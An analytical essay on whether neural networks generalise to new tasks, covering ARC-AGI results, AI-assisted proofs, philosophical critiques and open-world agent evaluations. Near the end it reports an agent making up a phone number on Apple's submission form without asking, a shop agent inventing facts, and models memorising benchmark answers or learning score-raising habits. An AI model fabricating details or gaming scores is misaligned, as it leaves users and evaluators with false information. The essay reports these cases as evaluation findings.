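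They then trained networks on "jump" only by itself, but on "walk", "run" and "look" in all sorts of commands, including "walk twice" and "run and look". On commands that put "jump" into those same patterns, the best network got 1.2% right. In another test, they trained networks on commands that need at most 22 actions and tested them on longer ones, and the best result was about 21%. This is the failure one would expect from Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity argument.

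Five years later the same two researchers showed that a network can learn to combine words if its training requires it. In *Human-like Systematic Generalization Through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023), they trained a small transformer on 100,000 made-up languages. In one language "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" "three times", while in the next the words meant something else. The network saw a few examples from each language and then had to carry out new instructions in it. Memorising word meanings wouldn't work, so training favoured a general method for working them out and combining them.

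The resulting network made fewer than 1% errors on the held-back "jump" commands. On a similar made-up language, 25 people got about 81% right, and the network did about as well and made similar mistakes. But it still failed completely on SCAN's longer commands.

Zhou and colleagues solved that part without special training in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They gave an ordinary language model 14 examples and had it break each command into shorter ones, which it then solved in order. The model got at least 99% right, compared with 16% when it wrote out its working in the usual way. SCAN had been online for years, so the model may have seen some of it, but that wouldn't explain the gap between the two methods. The failures of 2018 were real, but they came from the particular networks tested and how they were trained.

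### New kinds of task

Each of Chollet's ARC puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unfamiliar rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, for example by filling in every closed shape, and the solver has to apply that rule to another grid. Solving them requires only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. In *H-ARC* (2024), LeGris and colleagues found that people solved an average of 64% of the puzzles in one public set.

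The language model GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024, when the puzzles were five years old. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that a competition with cash prizes raised the best score on a hidden set of puzzles from 33% to 55.5% during 2024.

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, one of the early reasoning models, scored 75.7% on a set of 100 ARC-AGI puzzles. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists a retail cost of $2,680 for that run. o3 scored 87.5% with 172 times the computation, which would cost about $4,600 a puzzle at the same rate. A year later GPT-5.2 did about as well for around $12 a puzzle.

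The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its rules more often interact or depend on context. People averaged about 60%, while reasoning models at first scored in single digits. In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces puzzles with small games. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player receives a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a set of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal. The player has to experiment to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning.

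ARC-AGI-3 also measures how efficiently a system learns. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public with no special skill at puzzles and, for each level, calculated the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. An AI scores 100% only if it finishes every level of every game in no more actions than the median for that level.

| Version | People | Early AI scores | Best scores in late 2026 |
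|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 64% on average, on a public set | 0% (2020), 5% (2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | About 60% on average | Single digits | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 100%, by definition of the baseline | 0.51% | 100%, or 81.2% with only the model's own notes |

Most of the later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Ten entries there, from three companies, score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so the few puzzles they miss may be ambiguous or defective.

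The two figures for ARC-AGI-3 come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. A provider's own adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses it when it gets too long. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's report on the model OpenAI released in September, gives the model's best score as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7% with the adapter.

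The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to a popular comparison between that 99.9% and the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in July, because Sol used the standard harness. The objection is fair when the comparison is used to show how fast models improved, since the rise on the standard harness was from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. It is weaker as an objection to what the new model can do, because people also remember their reasoning between moves when they play the games.

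With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. But it was much more expensive than people were. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay for more than 1,000 human attempts at about $13 for each game tried plus $5 for each one finished.

The companies may have trained for the test. They knew the format, the foundation had published 25 of the games, and a company can easily generate thousands more. Results across versions of the test give this explanation some support. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and only 7.78% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, so most of its skill at the puzzles didn't carry over to the games. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the puzzles and 5.81% on the games. Each new version of the test brought scores down to almost nothing, and they took about five years to recover on the first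 version, about a year on the second and less than six months on the third.

The harness may explain part of the latest collapse. Zeng and colleagues built one that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. Using models available in July, it scored 99% on the public games, while the best verified score on the hidden games was still below 10%. Their scoring was generous, because a second model replayed any game on which the first scored below 80, and they kept the better result. Researchers can also tune a harness on public games. Still, a harness can't do much with a model that can't infer rules.

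The hidden games have rules that the models hadn't seen. Training on similar games doesn't teach those rules, but it can teach a good way to investigate unknown games, as Lake and Baroni's network learned to do with made-up languages. The ARC results are therefore strong evidence that networks can learn new rules in a familiar format, but weaker evidence that they can do so in formats their developers didn't anticipate.

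### New mathematics

A solution to a famous open problem is better evidence on new ideas, because no training set contained it.

AI's contributions to such problems were modest until recently. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to write and improve programs, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

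The results of 2026 are much more significant. The first concerns a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side one unit long. Erdős conjectured that for large n the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. People chose the question, the model produced the proof, and nine outside mathematicians verified it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

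The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. For example, (u, v) → (u − v², v) undoes the map (x, y) → (x + y², y). The conjecture was that polynomials can undo every map whose Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches volumes, is the same non-zero number everywhere. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. The map in the counterexample gives the same output for two different inputs, so nothing can undo it.

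Anyone with a computer algebra program can check a counterexample of this kind by multiplying out the polynomials. The mathematician Terence Tao worked through this one in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) and judged that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. That matters for both doubts because it means the model needed something better than fast trial and error.

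The Riemann hypothesis is more famous than either. It dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Riemann conjectured that all the zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. The proof came in three stages within four months:

1. In August, a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. It failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes what it found along the way. Building on earlier human work, it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, where the previous record was 41.6%.
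2. By October, AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps all the zeros at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked this proof, and quotes a mathematician who called the implications "staggering".
3. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

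Alpöge played an important part. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that, by his account, he began with an easier version of the problem and then steered the search towards a setting in which two ideas could perhaps be combined. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) says it is 17 million lines long, probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Within a day, independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it, and every step was valid.

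This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's argument about errors. If each line had even a 0.1% chance of an uncorrected mistake, the chance of 17 million correct lines would be effectively zero. The formula assumes that mistakes go uncorrected, but Lean rejects invalid steps and the model can try again. Reasoning models also catch some of their own mistakes without a checker, though less reliably.

The new ideas in the proof are harder to identify. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". So mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet understand why. The weaker October result may be better evidence of new ideas because experts have worked through it.

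Critics can still describe all of this as recombination of known techniques, and they may be right, but most human proofs also recombine known techniques, and generations of excellent mathematicians had access to nearly the same ones. If interpolation includes proving the Riemann hypothesis, then a system that only interpolates can do a great deal, and calling it interpolation gives little reason to doubt what networks will achieve. The proofs don't show whether an AI can choose worthwhile questions or invent concepts that open up a new field, because people had posed all of these problems precisely long before.

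### Easy questions and consistent answers

The same generation of models makes mistakes that a child might not. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, tests for such mistakes. In one question, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 groups, and each group has an original and three close variants. To qualify, a question had to be simple, and at least one earlier model had to have failed it.

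The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter measure, under which a model passes a group only if it answers all four versions correctly on each of four tries. Those five models passed an average of 86% of the groups, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4%. A model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 85% of the groups, because passing requires 16 correct answers.

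Four people answered each original question with at most pen and paper, and 90.8% of their answers were right. This figure overstates human accuracy, because Kelly and colleagues had already dropped every question that more than one of the four got wrong. Nobody asked people to answer all the variants repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. A person with an independent 90.8% chance of getting each version right would get all four right only about 68% of the time, even with one try at each. On this evidence, the best models are more accurate than an ordinary person working quickly, but it is surprising which questions the models get wrong.

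Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%), often when one object partly hid another. People showed the opposite pattern, with their highest accuracy on pictures and their lowest on mathematics and logic.

One probable reason is that a model converts a picture into a limited set of codes and then reasons about the codes, instead of looking at the picture repeatedly as a person does. If the codes don't include which mug has steam, further reasoning can't recover it. Consistent with this, when Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on the strict measure fell from 97.5% to 55.1% for mathematical questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% for visual ones. The test also gave models no tools, so they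 couldn't crop or enlarge part of a picture. Training data may contribute too, since captions on the internet seldom mention details such as which of six mugs has gone cold.

Some of the errors are what Marcus would predict. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle when the question had changed a key detail. Those are less than 1% of all answers, so networks do more than repeat familiar solutions, though they sometimes do that too. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three versions caused hardly any trouble. A change that a person would barely notice can still make networks fail.

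Forecasts depend on whether these weaknesses last. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 49.7% of the groups, and its successor, released about ten weeks later, passed 73.7%.

### Learning after training

A language model's weights usually stay fixed after its developer releases it, so it doesn't keep getting better at a job for years as a person does. Developers could keep training it on each user's work, but new training tends to damage what a network already knows, and a separate copy for every user would be expensive. The model can still learn from the text it is given during a task, but it loses whatever hasn't been saved when the task ends.

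Written notes are the usual remedy. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that play ARC-AGI-3 by testing guesses about a game in short bursts of actions. They keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs, which remain available when the context window fills up. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, and a system using a free Chinese model on a single graphics card scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. So a lot of learning is possible with fixed weights. But the gap between Astra's two harnesses shows how much a model can lose when it has only its notes to rely on. A game also lasts only hours, while people spend months or years learning a job.

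Networks trained from scratch also need far more examples than people do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly a hundred thousand times as much. The comparison isn't quite fair, because evolution had already shaped the child's brain and the child learns from much more than words.

A trained network may need only a few examples to learn something new. Astra learned new games in fewer actions than people did, after training on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, this prior experience counts against it, but an employer would care mainly about how quickly the finished system learns the work.

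Some evidence also suggests that networks can learn from less data. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small transformer trained from scratch on only about 1,000 puzzles, with no text. Training took an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. The network solved 44% of a public ARC-AGI-1 set, far more than GPT-4o, but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.

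### How the critics have responded

Chollet changed part of his view early. The Decoder quotes him as calling results like o3's "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He still thought that larger models and more data alone were no longer bringing much progress on his puzzles, and he attributed the new results to the systems' ability to adapt while working on a problem. This is consistent with his earlier writing, and GPT-4o's score of 5% supports it. But the systems that adapt are still neural networks, mostly with the same basic design, so his point counts against one way of using networks rather than against networks in general.

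His foundation has also had to give up a more specific prediction, made before it launched ARC-AGI-3, that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more actions than people. Astra needed about half as many as people did. The foundation calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't regard it as proof of artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world.

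Marcus argued in 2025 that reasoning models had proved him right, since they run code and so combine networks with symbols. The Riemann proof, with its Lean checker, also fits that description. His reading is defensible, but accepting it means giving up the prediction many people took from his earlier work, that systems built around language models would not get far beyond their training data. LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to found a company that builds models of the physical world. Proving theorems does not weaken his claim that text is a poor way to learn physical skills, and the perception errors in Humanity's First Exam give it some support.

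Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas rather than applying known ones. Scores from the first week will be more informative than scores from a year later, because developers won't yet have had time to train networks for the format. If networks again score near zero at first, that would support the view that they need fresh training for each new kind of task, unless a better harness quickly eliminates the shortfall.

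## What makes a problem simulated or real

Critics often say that the problems neural networks solve, such as ARC Prize's games, are only "simulated". That word can stand for three separate charges:

- The problem sits in an artificial world, such as a video game.
- The problem is a stand-in for the one people care about, as a written test is for driving.
- The machine only imitates thinking, whatever the problem is.

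A problem is simulated if it stands in for something else, even if its setting is ordinary. A written driving test takes place in an ordinary room, but it is simulated because nobody cares about the answers for their own sake. A chess tournament is a real problem despite the artificial world of the game, because the players want to win at chess.

### Imitating thought

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument that computers only imitate thinking in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching one batch with another. By following the rules, he gives answers so good that people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer also just follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that "no program by itself is sufficient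 for thinking".

Searle was arguing against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He did not object to "weak AI", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes as the view that computers simulate thought much as they simulate the weather, and that the simulations are useful for research. A common reply is that although the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system of man, rules and paper does.

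Philosophers still disagree about what makes a problem simulated or real, but a forecast of superintelligence doesn't depend on the answer, because superintelligence is defined only by performance. A program that simulates a mathematician can produce a proof that people check and use, even though a simulated storm doesn't make the streets wet.

The charge of imitation is also independent of the other two. A person playing a video game really thinks, though the world of the game is artificial. If Searle is right, a machine could run an actual shop at a profit and understand nothing. Some critics suggested putting the program in a robot with cameras and arms. Searle replied that the man in the room would then receive some symbols from a camera and send out others that moved an arm, but would understand no more than before. So moving a machine from a game into the actual world does not affect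 his argument.

### SHRDLU and its blocks

Searle thought his argument applied equally to SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. A person typed English sentences about toy blocks, pyramids and a box, and a television screen showed a simulated robot arm moving the objects.

The sample conversation in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) is still impressive. When the person asks for a big red block, the program first finds a space for the green block on top of it. The person defines a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and the program builds one. When the person keeps asking why it moved a block, the program traces its reasons back to the original request.

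Winograd chose this tiny world because understanding language requires knowledge of the subject. Someone who reads that Sam and Bill hoped to take some girls to the cinema but "they didn't have any money" knows that "they" means Sam and Bill, because the person who invites usually pays. Nobody could give a program everything a person knows, so Winograd picked a subject small enough to cover in depth.

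Winograd warned that a program may succeed because its author chose a problem that "some simple special-purpose solution" can handle. He also described a sentence that his own methods couldn't handle properly: "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." "It" means the table if the speaker has just asked for the tool box, but the bottle if the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish. Working this out takes a sense of what people want and what they do with tools and polish, and Winograd wrote that his program had only the tiniest bit of it.

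Researchers called such small domains microworlds, and hoped to make them gradually more realistic and join them together. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this could never work. In the 1988 paper *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, explained why by distinguishing a universe from a world. A universe is a set of related facts. A world, such as business or the theatre, is a body of objects, purposes, skills and practices that makes sense only to someone who already shares ordinary human concerns. On this view the blocks are a universe, and no number of such universes would add up to a world.

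A person can tell SHRDLU "the blue pyramid is mine", and the program will then answer questions about who owns what. But ownership in SHRDLU is only a label, with no connection to buying, lending, theft or quarrels between children.

Adding more rules doesn't obviously help. In a lecture at the University of Houston, Dreyfus (1998) discussed the rule that a child who already has one of something won't want another as a present. That may be true of kites, but not of dollar bills, marbles or cookies. These exceptions have exceptions too, since a child can have too many marbles.

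Dreyfus turned out to be right about programs with hand-written rules. Marvin Minsky, who led much of this work at MIT, had predicted that most of the problem of artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation, but he later called it one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken. Winograd lost faith in the approach and began teaching Heidegger, one of Dreyfus's favourite philosophers, to computer science students.

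Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert also made a fair point in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a furious 1968 reply. He accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none could exist.

The Dreyfus brothers agreed that a neural network doesn't need a written theory of the everyday world, but they suspected that the same difficulty would return in another form. A network that sees 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, if each number is double the last, or 14, if the gaps grow by two. A network that answers 14 has generalised, though perhaps not in the way its designer wanted. In a toy problem, the designer decides in advance which generalisations count and builds the network to suit, so much of the intelligence belongs to the designer. In real situations, the right generalisation depends on the context. The Dreyfus brothers thought a network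 might require human needs, emotions and a humanlike body to share people's sense of what is appropriate.

Language models are evidence against that last suggestion. They have no bodies, and no one gave them rules about polish, yet they handle Winograd's sentence about the Coke easily. They learned what matters to people from text that people wrote. Dreyfus was right about what SHRDLU lacked but too pessimistic about whether a machine could acquire it.

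### Brooks and the actual world

Dreyfus mainly objected to microworlds as stand-ins for everyday life, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected more to their being artificial. Winograd's program SHRDLU began with a list of facts, such as that B1 is a block, that B1 is red and that B2 supports B3. A robot with a camera begins with patches of light and has to work out that there are blocks in the scene. Winograd had already identified the blocks for SHRDLU and left out everything about the scene that didn't matter.

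Around 1990 Brooks argued that finding the relevant features of a messy scene is a large part of intelligence, and that researchers who picked out those features themselves left only the easy work to their machines. He wanted to build complete robots that sensed and acted in ordinary rooms from the start, even if they could do no more than an insect.

Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, replied that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying intelligence in real environments. An operating system, the software that manages a computer's files and programs, is a real environment. Other people change it while an agent is working, much of it is hidden from the agent, and a deleted file may be impossible to recover. His team's "softbot" for the UNIX operating system therefore had to plan with incomplete information and start acting before its plan was finished. It also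 cost far less than a robot. *Building Softbots for UNIX*, a preliminary report on the project by Etzioni, Neal Lesh and Richard Segal, contrasts this kind of work with "toy tasks" such as stacking blocks.

Etzioni's argument separates the charge that a machine works in an artificial world from the charge that its task is only a stand-in for a real one. A robot arm that stacks blocks on a laboratory table handles physical objects, but its task is still a stand-in. A program that tidies somebody's files handles nothing physical, but it does a job that the person wants done. A lot of paid work now consists of files, forms and messages, so a machine can solve many real problems without a body.

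### Performance and competence

People infer one another's general competence from how they perform a single task, but this inference is unreliable with machines. Brooks (2017) gives the example of someone who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park. Listeners rightly assume that this person also knows what shape a Frisbee is, whether people can eat one, and whether a three-month-old can play. The photo-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption but couldn't answer any of those questions. Brooks thought many bad predictions came from people making this inference about machines.

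Brooks's examples are out of date. Current models can both label the photo and answer the questions. He also wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than nine years later, a researcher had agents running on Claude write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

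The warning is still sound, as the agents' compiler illustrates. A human who wrote a compiler that good would probably also know how to make its output fast and keep its code in order. But the agents' compiler produced less efficient programs than the standard compiler does with its optimisations switched off, and when it reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something else.

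A network's failure at one simple task is also weak evidence about what else it can't do. An adult who couldn't count the steaming mugs in a picture would be unlikely to prove a theorem, but the same generation of networks can prove theorems and still miscount the mugs.

### Five tests of how real a problem is

"Simulated" and "real" are too vague to settle much, so it helps to ask five narrower questions about a problem:

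- Who formulates it? The solver may receive a precise statement or may have to work out what the problem is.
- Is the environment closed? In a closed environment, nothing can matter except what the rules allow.
- How does anyone judge success? A program may be able to check the answer, or people may have to decide, sometimes months later.
- Do errors have consequences outside the task?
- Did anyone know the answer beforehand?

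| Problem | Who formulates it | Closed? | Judge of success | Cost of errors | Answer known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess game | The rules | Yes | The rules | A lost game | Not in most positions |
| Exam question | The examiner | Yes | An answer key | A lower mark | Yes |
| Unsolved theorem | Mathematicians | Yes | Referees or a proof checker | Lost time | No |
| Protein structure | Biologists | Mostly | Laboratory experiments | Wasted research | Usually not |
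| Freelance commission | The client, often vaguely | No | The client | Lost pay and reputation | No |
| Running a shop | The shopkeeper | No | Customers and the accounts | Lost money and jobs | No |

An unproved theorem and an exam question are similar except in the last column. Both are stated precisely and set in a closed environment, and a wrong attempt at either does little harm. But a student may have memorised the answer to the exam question, while no network could have memorised the 2026 proofs. Even so, those proofs are almost no evidence that networks can work out what a client wants.

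Predicting protein structure is partly a simulated problem and partly a real one. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the chain. The contests that made DeepMind's AlphaFold famous used structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published, so the answers were known, though not to the contestants. For most proteins, nobody knew the structure. The problem is also less fully specified than it looks, because some proteins switch between shapes or have no stable shape, and a system that has to give one shape for every chain can't show when this is the case.

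None of the five tests measures difficulty. Mathematicians failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, while millions of people with no unusual talent run shops. For networks, running a shop has sometimes been the harder problem. In 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs put an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. According to Kapoor and colleagues, it lost a substantial amount of money through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts. With newer models the shop made a weekly profit, but journalists from *The Wall Street Journal* still talked the agent into giving away stock. Andon Labs has since given another Claude-based agent a three-year lease on a full-sized shop and told it to hire the staff and make a profit.

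An artificial world doesn't guarantee success either. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the video game *Pokémon Red*, a closed environment, and got stuck in one area for about 80 hours, though most children finish the whole game in around 25.

The tests do help predict where training will work. Developers can use reinforcement learning on a large scale if the environment is closed, a program can judge success, and errors do little harm. Proving a theorem meets all these conditions, even when the theorem is famous and unsolved. Running a shop barely meets them, because each attempt takes months and costs money, and a bad month may be due to the weather rather than the decision being tested.

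A real problem can also become artificial. Suppose a researcher takes a finished freelance commission, writes out exactly what the client turned out to want, and keeps the accepted work as a model answer. The subject is the same, but the task now has a precise statement, a closed environment and a known answer. Many benchmarks of professional work are made in roughly this way, and the conversion removes the features of real problems that critics of networks care about.

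### The critique in premises

Their argument has three premises:

1. Developers train and test neural networks on specified tasks.
2. Real problems are open-ended.
3. Success on specified tasks does not carry over to open-ended ones.

If all three are true, good test results are little reason to expect networks to solve real problems.

The best objection to the first premise is that a specified task can teach skills that aren't specific to it. Predicting the next token is a fully specified task, but the text includes people arguing about what a client meant, changing their plans and explaining why a business failed. A model that learns to predict such text well has to learn something about how people handle open-ended problems. The claim about testing is also less true than it used to be. Kapoor and colleagues describe evaluations ranging from single questions, through open-ended chat and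 agent benchmarks, to long projects in live settings. Still, most of the scores companies advertise come from specified tasks, so the premise is roughly right about the evidence people usually cite.

One objection to the second premise is that some real problems, such as proving theorems, are precisely specified, and that people routinely divide open-ended problems into specified parts. A manager whose customers keep leaving might ask one person to list who left and when, and another to compare prices with a competitor's. Dreyfus would add that somebody has to know which parts are worth asking for. If a machine instantly did the work that takes up 90% of the people's time, the whole job would take a tenth as long, but if it did only the work that takes up half their time, the job would still take half as long, however fast the machine was. Real problems are thus partly open-ended, and the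 premise matters most where deciding what to do is the slow part.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, an empirical claim that there are good reasons to suspect is at least partly true. Kapoor and colleagues point out that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for a developer to train on. Questions from well-known tests leak into training data. A model can also learn habits that raise its score but make it less useful. For example, if a medical test has no penalty for wrong answers, a model scores best by always guessing, which a doctor doesn't want from an assistant.

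The same paper gives reasons why tests might make networks look worse than they are. An agent may fail because it can't pass a website's check that it is human, or because a button doesn't respond, even though it could have done the actual work. Benchmarks contain hundreds of tasks, so researchers can afford to spend only a little on each, whereas the C compiler cost about $20,000.

Analysis alone can't determine which effects are larger. If the strong version of the premise is true and nothing carries over, people can ignore the test results. If the weak version is true and some ability carries over while some is lost, they should discount the results by an amount that has to be measured. One way to find out how much carries over is to compare test scores with results on real work. Another is to give an agent a real job and watch closely.

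### An agent publishes an app

Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX to do the second of these regularly. They call such studies "open-world evaluations" and classify them along five dimensions:

- openness: whether the agent deals with live users and services
- complexity and duration: whether the task would take a person days or weeks
- number of tasks: whether there are few enough to examine each one closely
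- human intervention: whether people may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability under test
- method of evaluation: whether researchers study the record of what the agent did, instead of relying on one score

No single dimension is decisive, and they count the Pokémon run although it took place in a closed game. The dimensions describe how researchers run an evaluation more than how real the problem is, and leave out who formulated the problem and whether anyone knew the answer.

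For their first experiment, the researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Earlier work had shown that agents could program, so they mainly wanted to know whether an agent could get through the bureaucracy of security certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy on a public web page, compliance questionnaires and Apple's review. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and an open software framework called OpenClaw. It had its own virtual Mac, an email account and the necessary developer accounts. The researchers told it that this was an evaluation and that they would count any help it didn't need.

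People spent about eight hours on the setup and did two trial runs that ended before anything was submitted to Apple. In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People had to step in five times. Four were for things the agent couldn't have avoided, such as a crash in OpenClaw and security dialogs that Apple doesn't let software click. The fifth was avoidable. The agent lost track of where it had stored the login details for the developer account and asked for help. After someone prompted it, it found a stored key and used that instead of logging in. It could do the step but had lost track of information during a long job, a failure that a short benchmark would be unlikely to reveal.

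The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied, which the researchers had set the agent to do every five minutes. Partway through, the agent handed the checks to smaller helper agents and shortened its notes without being asked, and the cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

This counts against the strong version of the third premise. An agent whose training relied heavily on specified tasks dealt with a real company's unpredictable process and finished the job. But this was only one run, and an agent with a 20% success rate could also have succeeded once. Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections, so the agent never had to respond to a rejection. The job was also less open-ended than it sounds, because the researchers had decided what would count as success, many people had published simple apps before,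 and the agent didn't have to find out what sort of app people wanted.

The real judge, Apple, was not strict. It approved the app even though the app's sound switch does nothing and a screenshot in the store has obvious formatting errors.

The researchers found the most revealing mistake only when they read the agent's records. Apple's form had a field for a phone number. The agent could have asked for one, as it did for help with the login details, but it made up a plausible number from a range reserved for fiction, and Apple accepted it. The warning about unnecessary requests for help may have encouraged this. Still, Apple presumably wants a number so that a reviewer can call somebody, and the made-up number would have been useless for that.

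## How benchmark scores compare with results on real work

In autumn 2025, AI models nearly matched people on GDPval, a set of professional tasks that experts wrote for OpenAI and trained reviewers graded. The best agent did acceptable work on only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of whole freelance projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the freelance test, reports both findings.

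The critics' third premise, that success on specified tasks doesn't carry over to open-ended ones, would explain the difference. But scores can be wrong in either direction, often on the same test, so the GDPval scores could have been too high or the freelance scores too low. The freelance projects could also have been longer.

### How a score can exceed the ability behind it

The simplest way for a benchmark score to overstate how well a model does real work is for the answers to leak into its training data. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI programming that OpenAI published in 2024, has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Each is based on a reported bug that was later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its change satisfies a set of hidden tests. But the real fixes are public, so they may be in the model's training data.

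OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of whether models had memorized the benchmark's problems or their solutions. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for 15 rounds to draw out anything they had memorized. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the task's identification code.

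GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem statement didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added it. Those 31 tasks are about 6% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by only six percentage points in the previous six months. Leaks could therefore account for a rise of that size, though nobody has measured how much of it they caused. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026.

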